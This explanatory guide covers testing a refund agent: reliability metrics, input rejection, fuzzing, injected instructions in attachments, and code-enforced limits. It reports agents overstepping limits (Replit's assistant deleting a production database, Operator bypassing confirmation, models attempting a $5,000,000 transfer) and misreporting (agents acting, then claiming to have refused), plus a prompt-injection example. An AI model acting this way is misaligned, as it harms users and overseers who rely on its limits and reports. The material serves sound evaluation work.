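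The corrected score measures consistency only in the runs that took place, so it can overstate an agent's underlying consistency. An agent that succeeds on every task with a probability of one half should score 0, but over five runs it will score 0.2 on average, because some tasks will by chance have the same result in four or all five runs.

The other consistency measures compare how often each type of action occurs, the order of the actions, and the variation in cost and time. For robustness, the researchers divide accuracy under changed conditions by normal accuracy and cap the result at 1. This ratio is a weaker check than the rewording relation for the refund agent. If a new wording makes an agent fail five tasks and solve five others it used to fail, the ratio is still 1, although ten results have changed.

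Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. The researchers group tasks by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence between 0 and 1 and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

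Compliance is the share of tasks without a rule violation. When an agent does break rules, the worst violation in the task gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, and the severity score is 1 minus the average weight. Higher scores therefore mean milder violations. The two combine into

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − severity score).

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability represented by the Brier score. The researchers leave safety out of the average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still look excellent. They treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint.

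### What the 15 models did

Over the two years, accuracy rose steeply, while reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Averaged over both benchmarks, the agents on Princeton University's tracker range from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in reliability. This difference is partly because a third of the reliability score is robustness, where the lowest agent already scores 0.84, leaving little room for improvement.

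The consistency results don't have that problem, and they still show little progress. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run but in a different order. Cost and computing effort also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Princeton University's *Agent* page for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lists consistency scores of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other. The page's accuracy figures show that the higher score is for τ-bench.

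Detailed scores for the 26 airline tasks appear in Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the last of which covers a small Anthropic model from 2024:

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.2 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.5% | 60.3% | 20.5% |
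| Outcome consistency | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.761 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 0.890 | 0.728 | 0.329 |
| Discrimination | 0.720 | 0.567 | 0.411 |
| Compliance | 0.936 | 0.949 | 0.359 |
| Severity score | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.300 |

Claude 3 Haiku is almost as consistent as GPT-5.2 but about a third as accurate, so its consistent results are mostly failures. Rewording doesn't reduce its accuracy.

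These accuracy figures fit three runs per task better than the five reported in the paper. GPT-5.5's 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 attempts, or 26 tasks run three times each. Five runs would make 130 attempts, and no whole number of successes out of 130 rounds to 79.5%. The outcome-consistency scores also fit three runs. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and Claude 3 Haiku on seven, so the models differ in consistency by only one or two tasks.

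The models differed more in how they handled rewording than in how they handled technical problems. On τ-bench most recent models coped well with rewording, but on GAIA several lost considerable accuracy. The researchers suggest that τ-bench allows few valid sequences of tool calls, which limits the damage from a misreading. On GAIA, they think, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may begin an entirely different search. The refund agent has few tools and resembles τ-bench in this respect, but judging a scratch is more open-ended than anything in those 26 tasks.

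Most models scored close to 1 under injected faults, but the test was milder than its fault rate of 0.2 suggests. In the published pseudocode, the fault injector retries a failed call up to three times before an error reaches the agent, with recovery chances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three retries fail with a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so the agent receives an error on only 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.105). In a run with ten tool calls, the agent has an 81% chance of receiving no errors. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle a broken payment service.

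Calibration improved clearly in newer models, especially Anthropic's, although nearly all agents remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. A shop needs good discrimination if it wants its refund agent to hand doubtful cases to staff. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every claim and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help staff decide which claims to check. When the researchers set aside the τ-bench tasks each agent was least confident about, accuracy on the rest rose noticeably only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

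Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, the kind of error the shop has most reason to fear. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, but GPT-5.5's severity score of 0.400 in the table means its violations had an average weight of 0.6, above the weight for medium severity. It broke rules in 6.4% of cases, yet its combined safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.96. Even without the other dimensions, combining frequency and severity into one number makes these violations look minor.

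### Limits, and whether better models would be enough

The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and that each ran with only one harness. GPT-4o, a language model, graded the rule violations and may have made mistakes. Temperature zero may also make agents look more consistent than they would be at the higher settings that sometimes give the best accuracy. With only 26 airline tasks, one faulty task can shift a score by several points. Predictability was better for almost every agent on the verified airline set, which leaves out the faulty tasks, than on the full set, because a wrong answer key makes a justifiably confident agent look overconfident.

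While auditing their harness for the GAIA runs, the researchers found that an agent could get the correct answers from a file it could access or from public websites that host copies of the benchmark. Some file paths also contained the benchmark's name, so the agent could tell which benchmark it was working on. The researchers fixed all three problems before the final version.

The researchers argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and harder benchmarks will keep appearing as models improve. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would make this unnecessary, since it would also be perfectly consistent and could safely claim complete confidence. Short of that, two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that developers can find and fix,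 while the other fails on different tasks each time. Accuracy on a benchmark's original wording also doesn't measure how much an agent's performance drops when users phrase things differently.

The reply is convincing at today's accuracy but becomes somewhat less convincing as accuracy rises, at least for outcome consistency. An agent with 80% accuracy can score anywhere from 0.36, if it fails at random, to 1, if it always fails on the same tasks. At 99% accuracy, the lowest possible score is 0.96. Even then, an agent handling 10,000 claims a month for a shop would make 100 wrong decisions, and it would still matter whether they all concerned one kind of claim that the shop's staff could take over.

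## Testing whether the agent rejects bad input

A refund agent should reject some requests before it makes a refund decision, such as one that quotes someone else's order or says only that "it arrived damaged". Input rejection means declining such a request, or asking the customer about it, instead of acting on it as it stands. An agent can fail by acting on bad input (a false acceptance) or by turning away a valid request (a false rejection).

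The agent's input includes the customer's message, attachments such as photographs and repair estimates, the results of tool calls, and any notes the harness stores about a customer between conversations. Each of these can be wrong, incomplete or written by somebody who wants to influence the agent. Testing only with odd messages won't show how the agent handles an order record that lacks a price, or an old note that mixes up two customers.

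### The checks and their order

The refund agent needs five checks:

| Check | Example of bad input | What decides | How the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and size | A photograph that won't open | Code | It turns away a good file in a format nobody listed |
| Types and ranges | A claim for minus €50 | Code | A wrong value has a valid form, such as the number of another order |
| Sender and permissions | A claim on someone else's order | Code | It trusts a customer number that the model copied from the message |
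| Scope and feasibility | A request for tax advice, or for a refund in cash | A model for scope, code or a model for feasibility | The model tries anyway, or treats an unusual claim as off-topic |
| Missing information | "It arrived damaged" | Mostly a model | The model invents the missing detail |

Checks in code come first because they take little compute and give the same result every time. The harness also has to verify the sender's identity before the agent asks anything about the claim. Asking a stranger "Do you mean the desk lamp or the mirror?" reveals what the customer bought.

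The agent often can't complete the last two checks before it starts work. A claim about a scratched lamp looks valid until the courier's record shows that the parcel never arrived. Testers therefore have to plant some faults in tool results as well as messages.

Missing information is hard for code to detect because a model can fill the gap with a guess. In a case from *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user asked an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist but didn't name the company, and the agent added Apple. Its tool call was complete and well formed, so no check on format or type would have stopped it. When the user named Zeta Corp, the agent added it but left Apple on the list.

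An agent doesn't need to ask about every piece of missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) calls missing information "outcome-critical" if the task fails without it, "divergent" if the agent may produce a valid result that the user didn't intend, and "benign" if the agent succeeds anyway. If a customer who bought two lamps reports a scratch without saying which lamp, the missing detail is divergent because the agent may refund the wrong purchase. The lamp's colour is benign, so asking for it wastes the customer's time.

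### What counts as a correct rejection

A rejection is correct if the agent causes no side effects, gives an accurate reason, and lets the customer fix the request where a valid version exists. The tester can look for side effects in the ledger and the trajectory, and compare the agent's reason with the planted fault. If the only problem is a missing photograph and the agent replies that it can't find the order, it was right to stop, but the customer will try to fix the wrong problem. To check that the customer can fix the request, the tester supplies the photograph and confirms that the claim goes through.

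*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models tasks that contained a reason not to act, and checked both what the agents did and what they told the user. A program searched the tool calls for the action the agent should have withheld, and a language model judged whether the final message refused or asked for clarification. In 59.9% of runs the agent held back and told the user. In 19.7% it did neither. In 17.8% it held back but did not make clear that it had declined, and in 2.6% (115 runs) it acted and then claimed to have refused. Checking only the message would pass those 115 runs, and checking only the database would pass the 17.8%.

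The order of the agent's steps matters too. In one task the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before they pointed out the contradiction, so the user had already lost their seat when they learned of the problem.

The agent should refuse when nothing the customer could add would make the request acceptable, as with a claim on someone else's order. It should ask when the customer can supply what is missing. It should hand the case over when the request may be valid but the agent can't settle it or lacks the authority to. Liu and colleagues accept either a refusal or a question as correct, which is reasonable for a broad benchmark but too lenient for the shop. If a customer claims on someone else's order and the agent asks for a photograph, it has paid nothing, but it has treated that customer as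 the order's owner.

### Pairing bad requests with valid ones

An agent that refuses everything would pass any test suite made up only of bad requests. The tester can prevent this by pairing each bad request with a valid one that is nearly identical. Suppose that the shop accepts damage claims for 30 days after delivery and can pay refunds only to the card the customer used:

| Type of test | Valid version | Bad version | Correct response to the bad version |
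|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary value | Customer reports damage on day 30 | Customer reports damage on day 31 | Refuse and state the deadline |
| Malformed data | Order record shows €120 paid | Order record has no price | Hand over |
| Contradictory data | Courier's record shows delivery | Courier's record shows a lost parcel | Hand over |
| Missing information | "The base arrived scratched" | "It arrived damaged" | Ask what is damaged |
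| Impossible request | Refund to the original card | Refund in cash | Refuse and offer the card |

AgentAbstain consists of 263 pairs, each with a valid version and a bad version that differ by one change to the instruction, the tools or the data. If an agent handles the two versions differently, the cause is either that change or chance variation between runs. An agent passes a pair only if it acts on the valid version and holds back on the bad one, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts at random with probability p passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

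Good pairs of tasks take work to build. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) built 516 tasks for *AppWorld-UL* by altering tasks that an agent could complete alone in simulated versions of nine everyday apps. They removed a detail from the instruction, made the goal impossible or raised the stakes enough that the agent should ask for approval. Each alteration took about six hours to design, program and verify.

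The researchers knew exactly what they had removed, so they could also test whether the user could repair the request. In one task, the user wants to forward an email to an address that doesn't exist. A language model plays the user and has the correct address, but reveals it only if the agent reports the problem. The test then checks that the email went to the right person. If the agent asks about anything else, the simulated user tells it to decide for itself. The researchers reviewed 312 of the simulated user's replies and judged 4 of them wrong.

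Liu and colleagues instead generated their tasks and simulated environments automatically, and used programs and other language models to check the results. Three people then reviewed 100 of the pairs and rated between 94% and 98% of them as well designed. At those rates, a team that generated 500 pairs could expect about 10 to 30 faulty ones, each of which would lower the score of an agent that behaved correctly.

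### Generated inputs

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs to find ones that break it. Random strings are of little use for testing an agent, because customers don't write that way. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović et al., 2025) reports that a well-known conventional fuzzer ran on an agent's tool for several hours without producing one realistic input.

ToolFuzz first tests the tool without the agent. It generates arguments until some of them cause an error, then asks a language model whether the tool's documentation permits those arguments. If it does, the model writes a natural request that contains them, and ToolFuzz sends this request to the whole agent. A request counts as a finding only if the tool fails again. For example, one map-search tool accepted only inputs shorter than 100 characters, a limit its documentation didn't mention. A request with a long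 list of addresses made the tool fail, and the agent passed the raw error message on to the user. When another request asked for the nearest hospital in the Andromeda Galaxy, the agent reported zero results without explaining that the request was impossible.

ToolFuzz found 41 distinct errors with 3,297 requests. GPT-4o, when simply asked to write requests that would break a tool, found 38 with 28,824 requests. When it could also read the tool's source code, it found 42 with 20,440.

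Wrong answers are harder to detect than crashes. To find them, ToolFuzz rewords a request several times and flags it if the tool calls and their results both differ and the agent's answer doesn't match what a language model expects. Manual inspection showed that 534 (46%) of the 1,156 flagged requests were false alarms, compared with 91% and 92% for the simpler methods. All these experiments used models from 2024. Newer models may call tools more accurately, but an undocumented limit of 100 characters is a fault in the tool whichever model uses it.

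*ToFu* (2026) describes a fuzzer for security faults in tools. A language model helps match each argument with suitable checks, but the checks are fixed rules that determine whether the tool has accepted a bad value. For the refund agent, such a test might send the payment tool another customer's order number, which has the right number of digits. The tool should reject the call regardless of how the agent's model classified the request.

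### Why most rejections can be wrong

Suppose the shop receives 10,000 requests in a month and 100 of them are bad. The agent catches 95% of the bad requests and wrongly rejects 2% of the valid ones.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Valid requests | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 rejections are right, or 32%. Both error rates look low, but there are 99 times as many valid requests as bad ones. If b is the share of requests that are bad, c the share of bad requests caught and f the share of valid requests rejected, then

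share of rejections that are right = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f).

In a paired test set, half of the inputs are bad, so b is 0.5 and 98% of the same agent's rejections would be correct. A tester should therefore report c and f separately and combine them using the shop's own value of b. For even half of the shop's rejections to be correct, f must be below about 0.96%. To show at 95% confidence that f is below this limit, the tester needs roughly 310 different valid requests, with none rejected.

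Whether 198 false rejections are too many depends on what the agent does in each case. An unnecessary question takes a customer a minute to answer, while an unjustified refusal may drive the customer away. The five false acceptances also vary in seriousness, since refunding a stranger's order is worse than granting a refund requested a day after the deadline.

### How well agents recognise bad input

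Earlier research mostly tested whether models decline to answer questions. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much medicine to give a dog whose weight the user hasn't stated. They tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than comparable models without it. The reasoning-trained models often made up the missing facts and gave a definite answer even when their intermediate reasoning expressed doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to decline the unsolvable ones.

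These results come from older models, and AbstentionBench used a language model to grade abstentions, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that models were usually right when they abstained. This finding is encouraging about over-refusal, but it depends on the proportion of unanswerable questions in the datasets, so the shop can't assume the same of its own agent.

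AgentAbstain's models, which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were on average right on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act but only 59.1% of those where they should hold back. No model got both versions right in more than 59.5% of pairs. The two best models reached almost the same score in different ways:

| Model | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should hold back | Both versions correct |
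|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |

A shop that worries most about wrongful payments would prefer Opus 4.7's profile. Its 23.5% failure rate on valid tasks counts any failure, whether the agent wrongly rejects a task or attempts it and gets stuck.

The kind of fault mattered more than when the agent could first notice it. Agents got 67% of pairs right when the bad version lacked a necessary tool, but only 28% when it contained conflicting evidence, such as a file dated 2024 that the registry listed as 2025. When evidence of the fault became available only during the run, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received it in a tool result. Agents were no more careful when a mistake would change data than when it would only produce a wrong report. Each model attempted each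 task once, and GPT-5.4 both took the test and judged the final messages, so small differences between models mean little. The 21-point average gap between acting and holding back is much too large to dismiss for these reasons.

### How often agents ask

In AppWorld-UL, the best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, both asked everything it needed to and completed the task in 48.6% of cases. An agent running on GPT-5.5 did both in 41.8%. The GPT-5.5 agent completed 78.1% of the tasks when the researchers gave it all the missing information at the start, and 12.8% when the simulated user refused to answer. The 78.1% score doesn't require the agent to ask anything, so it isn't strictly comparable with 41.8%, but most of the difficulty evidently lay in getting the information from the user. Some agents never noticed the problem. Others noticed it but invented an answer, asked too vaguely to get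 a useful reply, or forgot an earlier requirement once the user had replied.

The harness affects how often an agent asks for clarification. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, each with a complete version and six versions in which something was unclear or missing. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. On the unclear or incomplete versions, agents in the NullClaw harness asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs, while the same models in the other three harnesses asked in 8.5% to 10.7%. A developer who tests a model in one harness and deploys it in another may therefore find that it asks for clarification more or less often than it did in testing.

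Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so a run in which the agent sensibly stopped to ask counted as incomplete. To estimate what answers would have achieved, the researchers replaced the result of every run that asked a question with the average result for the same agent on the complete version of the task:

| Version of the task | Completed | Kept the rules | Both | Both, if users had answered (estimate) |
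|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The last row is the most worrying for the shop. When the instructions left out a rule, agents finished as many tasks as before but almost always broke the rule, and they rarely asked about it. A developer who drops the photograph requirement while shortening the refund agent's prompt shouldn't expect the agent to ask whether such a rule exists, though it would be harsh to blame the agent for breaking a rule nobody told it about.

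Even the newest models seldom ask about missing requirements. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, includes information tasks in which users often leave requirements unstated. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of these cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model exceeded 5%. The models asked 609 questions in total, of which only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% concerned a requirement the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement. The simulated user also contradicted the task in 9% of its answers.

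In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents on mobile phones, agents often failed to recognise that they needed to ask a question, but the questions they did ask were almost always well phrased, so poor wording doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Testers also need to include complete requests, because *CLEAT* (2026) shows that methods that ask about vague requests equally often can differ substantially in how well they tell vague requests from complete ones. For the refund agent, this means counting the questions it asks about a complete request, such as "The base arrived scratched", as well as those it asks about a vague one, such as "It arrived damaged".

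### Instructions inside documents

A repair estimate attached to a claim about a lamp might contain a sentence telling the agent that the shop has already approved a full refund. The shop's developers and the customer can both instruct the agent, within limits, but text in a document has no authority of its own. The agent should use the estimate as evidence about the lamp and ignore the sentence about the refund. Web pages, tool results and stored notes can also contain such text, and Huang and colleagues list several benchmarks that test agents against it. Stored notes need particular care because a false statement saved today can affect a conversation next month.

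The tester can again use a pair of inputs, here the same estimate with and without the added sentence. Both should lead to the same decision, apart from the usual variation between runs. The suite also needs a harmless document that contains a request, such as a letter in which the customer asks for a full refund, to catch a filter that blocks every document containing an instruction.

Developers often place a filter in front of the model to detect such text, but no filter catches all of it, because people can phrase the same instruction in countless ways. If a filter catches 99% of such documents and the shop receives 1,000 of them, ten still reach the model. Huo and colleagues note that hostile inputs are difficult to construct systematically, so catching all the known examples is weak evidence that a filter will catch new ones.

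The shop therefore also needs limits on the agent's actions that still apply after a bad input gets through. In AgentAbstain, three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 in a task where they should have abstained, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

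## Testing limits on outputs and actions

The shop can set limits of its own instead of relying on an account to run empty. A limit is a rule on outputs or actions that code can check, and the refund agent needs five kinds:

| Limit | Example | What enforces it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | The amount is a number | Constrained decoding, or the parser | Malformed and incomplete replies |
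| Values and permissions of one call | At most €200, and only on the customer's own order | A check before the tool runs | Amounts just below, at and above the limit; a stranger's order |
| Order of calls | The agent looks up an order before refunding it | A record of completed steps | Calls in the wrong order |
| Totals over time | Refunds on an order never exceed the sum paid | A check against the ledger | Several calls, in one conversation and in many |
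| Final state of the outside system | A claim changes only the order it concerns | Database permissions, or a comparison after the run | Copies of the database from before and after |

A tester can check most of these limits with canned replies. However, an agent can stay within all of them and still make poor decisions, such as refunding the full €120 price of a lamp for every scratch.

### Constrained decoding

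The harness can wait for the model's complete reply and reject it if it doesn't parse. Constrained decoding prevents format errors earlier, while the model is still generating. It repeats four steps for every token:

1. The model computes a probability for each possible next token.
2. A program that holds the required format works out which tokens could continue a valid reply from this point.
3. The program sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the rest until they add up to one.
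4. The decoder picks one of the remaining tokens, and the program moves to the next position in the format.

Suppose the refund agent's reply so far is `{"order": "4417", "amount": ` and the format requires a number next. The model gives a 55% probability to a quotation mark, which would begin a word such as "fifty", 30% to the digit 5, 10% to the digit 6 and 5% to a letter. The program excludes the quotation mark and the letter. The two digits keep their 3-to-1 ratio, so their probabilities rise to 75% and 25%.

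A reply generated in this way always parses unless it is cut off at its maximum length, so the parser still needs a test with an incomplete reply. But a correctly formatted reply can still contain wrong values. A request to refund €500 on order 4471 is as well formed as one to refund €50 on order 4417. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study of where agents go wrong in long tasks, reports that agents often produce tool calls with valid syntax that conflict with the rules they were given. The study attributes this to the length of the conversation, because models make less use of instructions in the middle of a long text.

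A strict format can even cause a wrong value. If a customer with two orders hasn't said which one arrived damaged, a format that requires an order number forces the model to supply one anyway. The format should therefore allow a valid alternative, such as an empty value or a separate request to ask the customer. A tester can check this by sending the real model a claim that doesn't identify the order and confirming that the agent uses the alternative.

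### Single calls and their order

The €250 request from the harness tests is a typical test of one call. Besides amounts at the limit, the tester should try minus €190. A check that only tests whether the amount exceeds €200 lets a negative refund through, and if the harness adds that refund to the running total, the total falls and leaves room for further payments. To test permissions, the tester has the canned model request a refund on another customer's order and supply that customer's number. The harness should ignore the number and use the identity from the login.

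To enforce a sequence of steps, the harness records each completed step and unlocks a tool only when the required step is in the record. In one test, the canned model requests a refund before looking up any order. In another, it looks up order 4417 and then requests a refund on order 4502, which exposes a harness that records that a look-up took place but not which order it was for. The harness must block both requests and still allow a refund on an order that has been looked up.

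Results from Cuadron and colleagues suggest that a test prescribing the whole sequence of calls would be too strict. They compared agents' runs on τ-bench with correct reference runs, counting actions that change something, such as a refund, separately from those that only gather information. Each extra or missing action of the first kind cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and domain, while each of the second kind cut them by 1% to 19%. Some of this difference comes from the scoring, since τ-bench judges success mainly by the final database, which a look-up can't alter. Still, an extra look-up did little harm, so a test should specify only which steps must come before a change.

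*ToolSandbox*, another benchmark for agents that talk to a simulated user, checks for milestones that a run must reach and events that must never happen, according to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). For the refund agent, a milestone could be receiving the photograph before paying for a scratch, and a forbidden event could be making any payment before the identity check.

### Five refunds of €190

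Suppose a customer paid €400 for a shelf, and the agent issues five refunds of €190 on that order:

| Refund | Within €200? | Total paid without a total limit | Total paid with a limit of €400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | €190 | €190 |
| Second | Yes | €380 | €380 |
| Third | Yes | €570 | €380 |
| Fourth | Yes | €760 | €380 |
| Fifth | Yes | €950 | €380 |

A harness that checks only single calls pays out €950, which is €550 more than the customer spent. If a₁ to aₙ are the refunds on an order and P is the price paid, the first limit requires each aᵢ ≤ 200 and the second requires a₁ + … + aₙ ≤ P. No test of a single request on a fresh order can show whether the second limit works. The tester needs a sequence:

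```python
def test_refunds_stay_within_price():
    shop = FakeShop(order="4610", customer="c81", paid=400.00)
    for _ in range(5):
        model = CannedModel([
            tool_call("issue_refund", order="4610", amount=190.00),
            text("We have dealt with your claim."),
        ])
        run_agent(model, shop, customer="c81",
                  message="The shelf in order 4610 is damaged.")

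    assert sum(shop.payments) == 380.00
```

Each pass through the loop starts a new conversation, so a harness that keeps the running total in conversation memory would restart at zero each time and fail the test. One that reads the total from the ledger would pass. The assertion requires exactly €380 because a harness that blocked every refund would also stay below €400.

A total limit can still fail when two requests arrive at the same moment. Suppose the shop has already refunded €190 on the shelf, and two conversations each request another €190. If both checks read the ledger before either refund is recorded, both calculate 190 + 190 = 380 and approve. The total then reaches €570. To prevent this, the harness has to check the total and reserve the money in one indivisible step. A tester can hold two requests just before the check, release them together and check whether the total exceeds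 the limit.

The second refund in the table stays within the price, but it brings the total the agent has paid without a person's approval to €380. If the shop meant the €200 limit to apply to a whole claim, the harness has to compare the total paid on that claim with €200. The tester can't tell from the code whether the shop meant the limit to apply to each refund or to the whole claim, so the tester has to ask before writing the test.

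### Instructions in a prompt and rules in code

A developer could also write the €200 limit into the prompt, but the agent may not follow it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* describes how, in 2025, an AI assistant from Replit, a software-building platform, deleted a live production database despite instructions that forbade it. The paper also mentions that OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, bypassed the user's confirmation and made an unauthorised purchase.

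An instruction in a prompt is part of the model's input, so it can make a forbidden action less likely, but the action remains possible as long as the agent has a tool and an account that can carry it out. The deletion would have failed, whatever the assistant requested, if the database account had lacked the right to delete. Instructions and rules enforced in code also need different tests. A tester can only estimate how often the model breaks an instruction, and a violation rate of 1% is still plausible after 300 runs without a violation. For a rule in code, correct results on a few prepared requests just inside and outside the limit are strong evidence that the rule works.

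Instructions remain useful because some rules, such as not promising anything the shop can't deliver, are hard to express in code. An agent whose prompt states the €200 limit will also be blocked less often, which spares customers a delay.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, developed a small language for enforcing rules while an agent runs. A rule consists of a trigger, one or more conditions and a response. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, who is the user's son. To keep the agent from paying some other Bob, a rule asks the user for confirmation whenever the recipient is not a verified family member. The refund limit would look like this:

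```
rule @large_refund
trigger
    issue_refund
check
    amount_over_200
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The software intercepts the agent before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes. If a rule's trigger occurs and all its conditions are true, the software applies the rule's response. It can end the run, ask a person, carry out a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider. Having the model reconsider is the weakest option because it leaves the decision with the model.

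Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on an agent that writes and runs code. They gave it 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. The agent refused many of them but planned to run code for 422. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The paper reports more than 90%, probably because it leaves out two categories in which the researchers found that the planned code didn't contain the requested flaw, so there was nothing to flag. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. Of the 31 they missed, 22 involved side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak secrets through indirect signs such as timing.

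The researchers then inspected the flagged programs in the role of the user and approved 58 of them as harmless. About one alarm in six was therefore false, and each false alarm took up a person's attention. In a second experiment, with a simulated household robot, triggering a rule ended the run instead of prompting the user for approval. With the rules, the robot carried out no dangerous instructions in any of the ten categories, down from as much as 79% without them. But it also completed fewer safe tasks, 54.26% instead of 58.62%. Wang and colleagues consider this relative loss of about 7% perhaps acceptable, but it might not be in other settings, such as a shop where the rules blocked 7% of valid refunds.

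Checking the conditions took only 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, while a whole run took 10 to 25 seconds. These figures exclude the time a person takes to respond, which could be hours for the refund agent.

Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the dataset's own descriptions of the risks, so the results are better evidence about known dangers than about unforeseen ones. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a tenth of the cases. On the remaining cases, its rules for the code agent flagged 87.26% of the risky programs. Some of o1's rules were too narrow and protected only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as a rule against harmful spills that banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. Testers can find both kinds of error by pairing each forbidden action with a similar one that the rule should allow.

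### Comparing the final database

A limit on the final state applies whatever steps the agent took to reach it. τ-bench tests such a limit by comparing the agent's final database with the one that the correct actions would produce. It enforces some policy rules in the tools and leaves others to the agent. If the agent tries to charge a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. If the agent books the wrong number of paid bags, the tool accepts the booking, and only the final comparison can catch the mistake.

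The comparison catches wrong amounts, missing changes and extra changes, including any that the agent doesn't mention to the customer. It doesn't catch these:

- The agent reads a stranger's order, which changes nothing.
- It issues a refund without the required confirmation.
- It makes a wrong change and reverses it before the conversation ends.
- It performs the right changes in a forbidden order.
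- It affects something outside the database, for example by sending an email.

*A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which uses the same kind of scoring, acknowledges that a single yes-or-no check on the end state doesn't measure efficiency or the quality of the interaction. It adds that τ-bench supports further checks on actions and messages, but in most tasks these don't count towards the main score. This is one reason the Princeton researchers judged rule compliance separately, using the whole trajectory.

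The method also depends on the expected state being right. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, and in some of those tasks the expected state was wrong. In one case, the airline's policy allows compensation for a delayed flight only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation. The customer wanted to do neither, yet the expected database contained a certificate for $150, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy. If an agent that followed the policy failed all 24 faulty tasks, it could score at most 52%.

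The retail tasks had similar problems. The shop's policy allows exchanges only for a different version of the same product, but one answer key required exchanging an item for itself. Other tasks told the customer to pay "with the credit card" when several cards were on file. Cuadron and colleagues corrected both sets of tasks and published them as τ-bench Verified.

Later versions also changed what the benchmark checks. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer also has tools, for example to switch off airplane mode on a phone. A task can now combine the database comparison with required actions, assertions about the final state, and statements about the conversation that a grader checks. The telecom tasks use only assertions about the final state, such as that the customer's mobile service is connected, so the agent and the customer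 may reach that state in any way.

The researchers built these tasks from small components, each with a function that creates a problem, one that solves it and one that checks the result. Combining components from 15 groups gave 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. A program verified every task by creating the problems, applying the solutions and confirming that the checks passed only after every solution was in place. An agent therefore cannot pass a task by doing nothing. This procedure would have exposed an answer key that fails to solve the customer's problem, but not one that solves it by breaking the policy.

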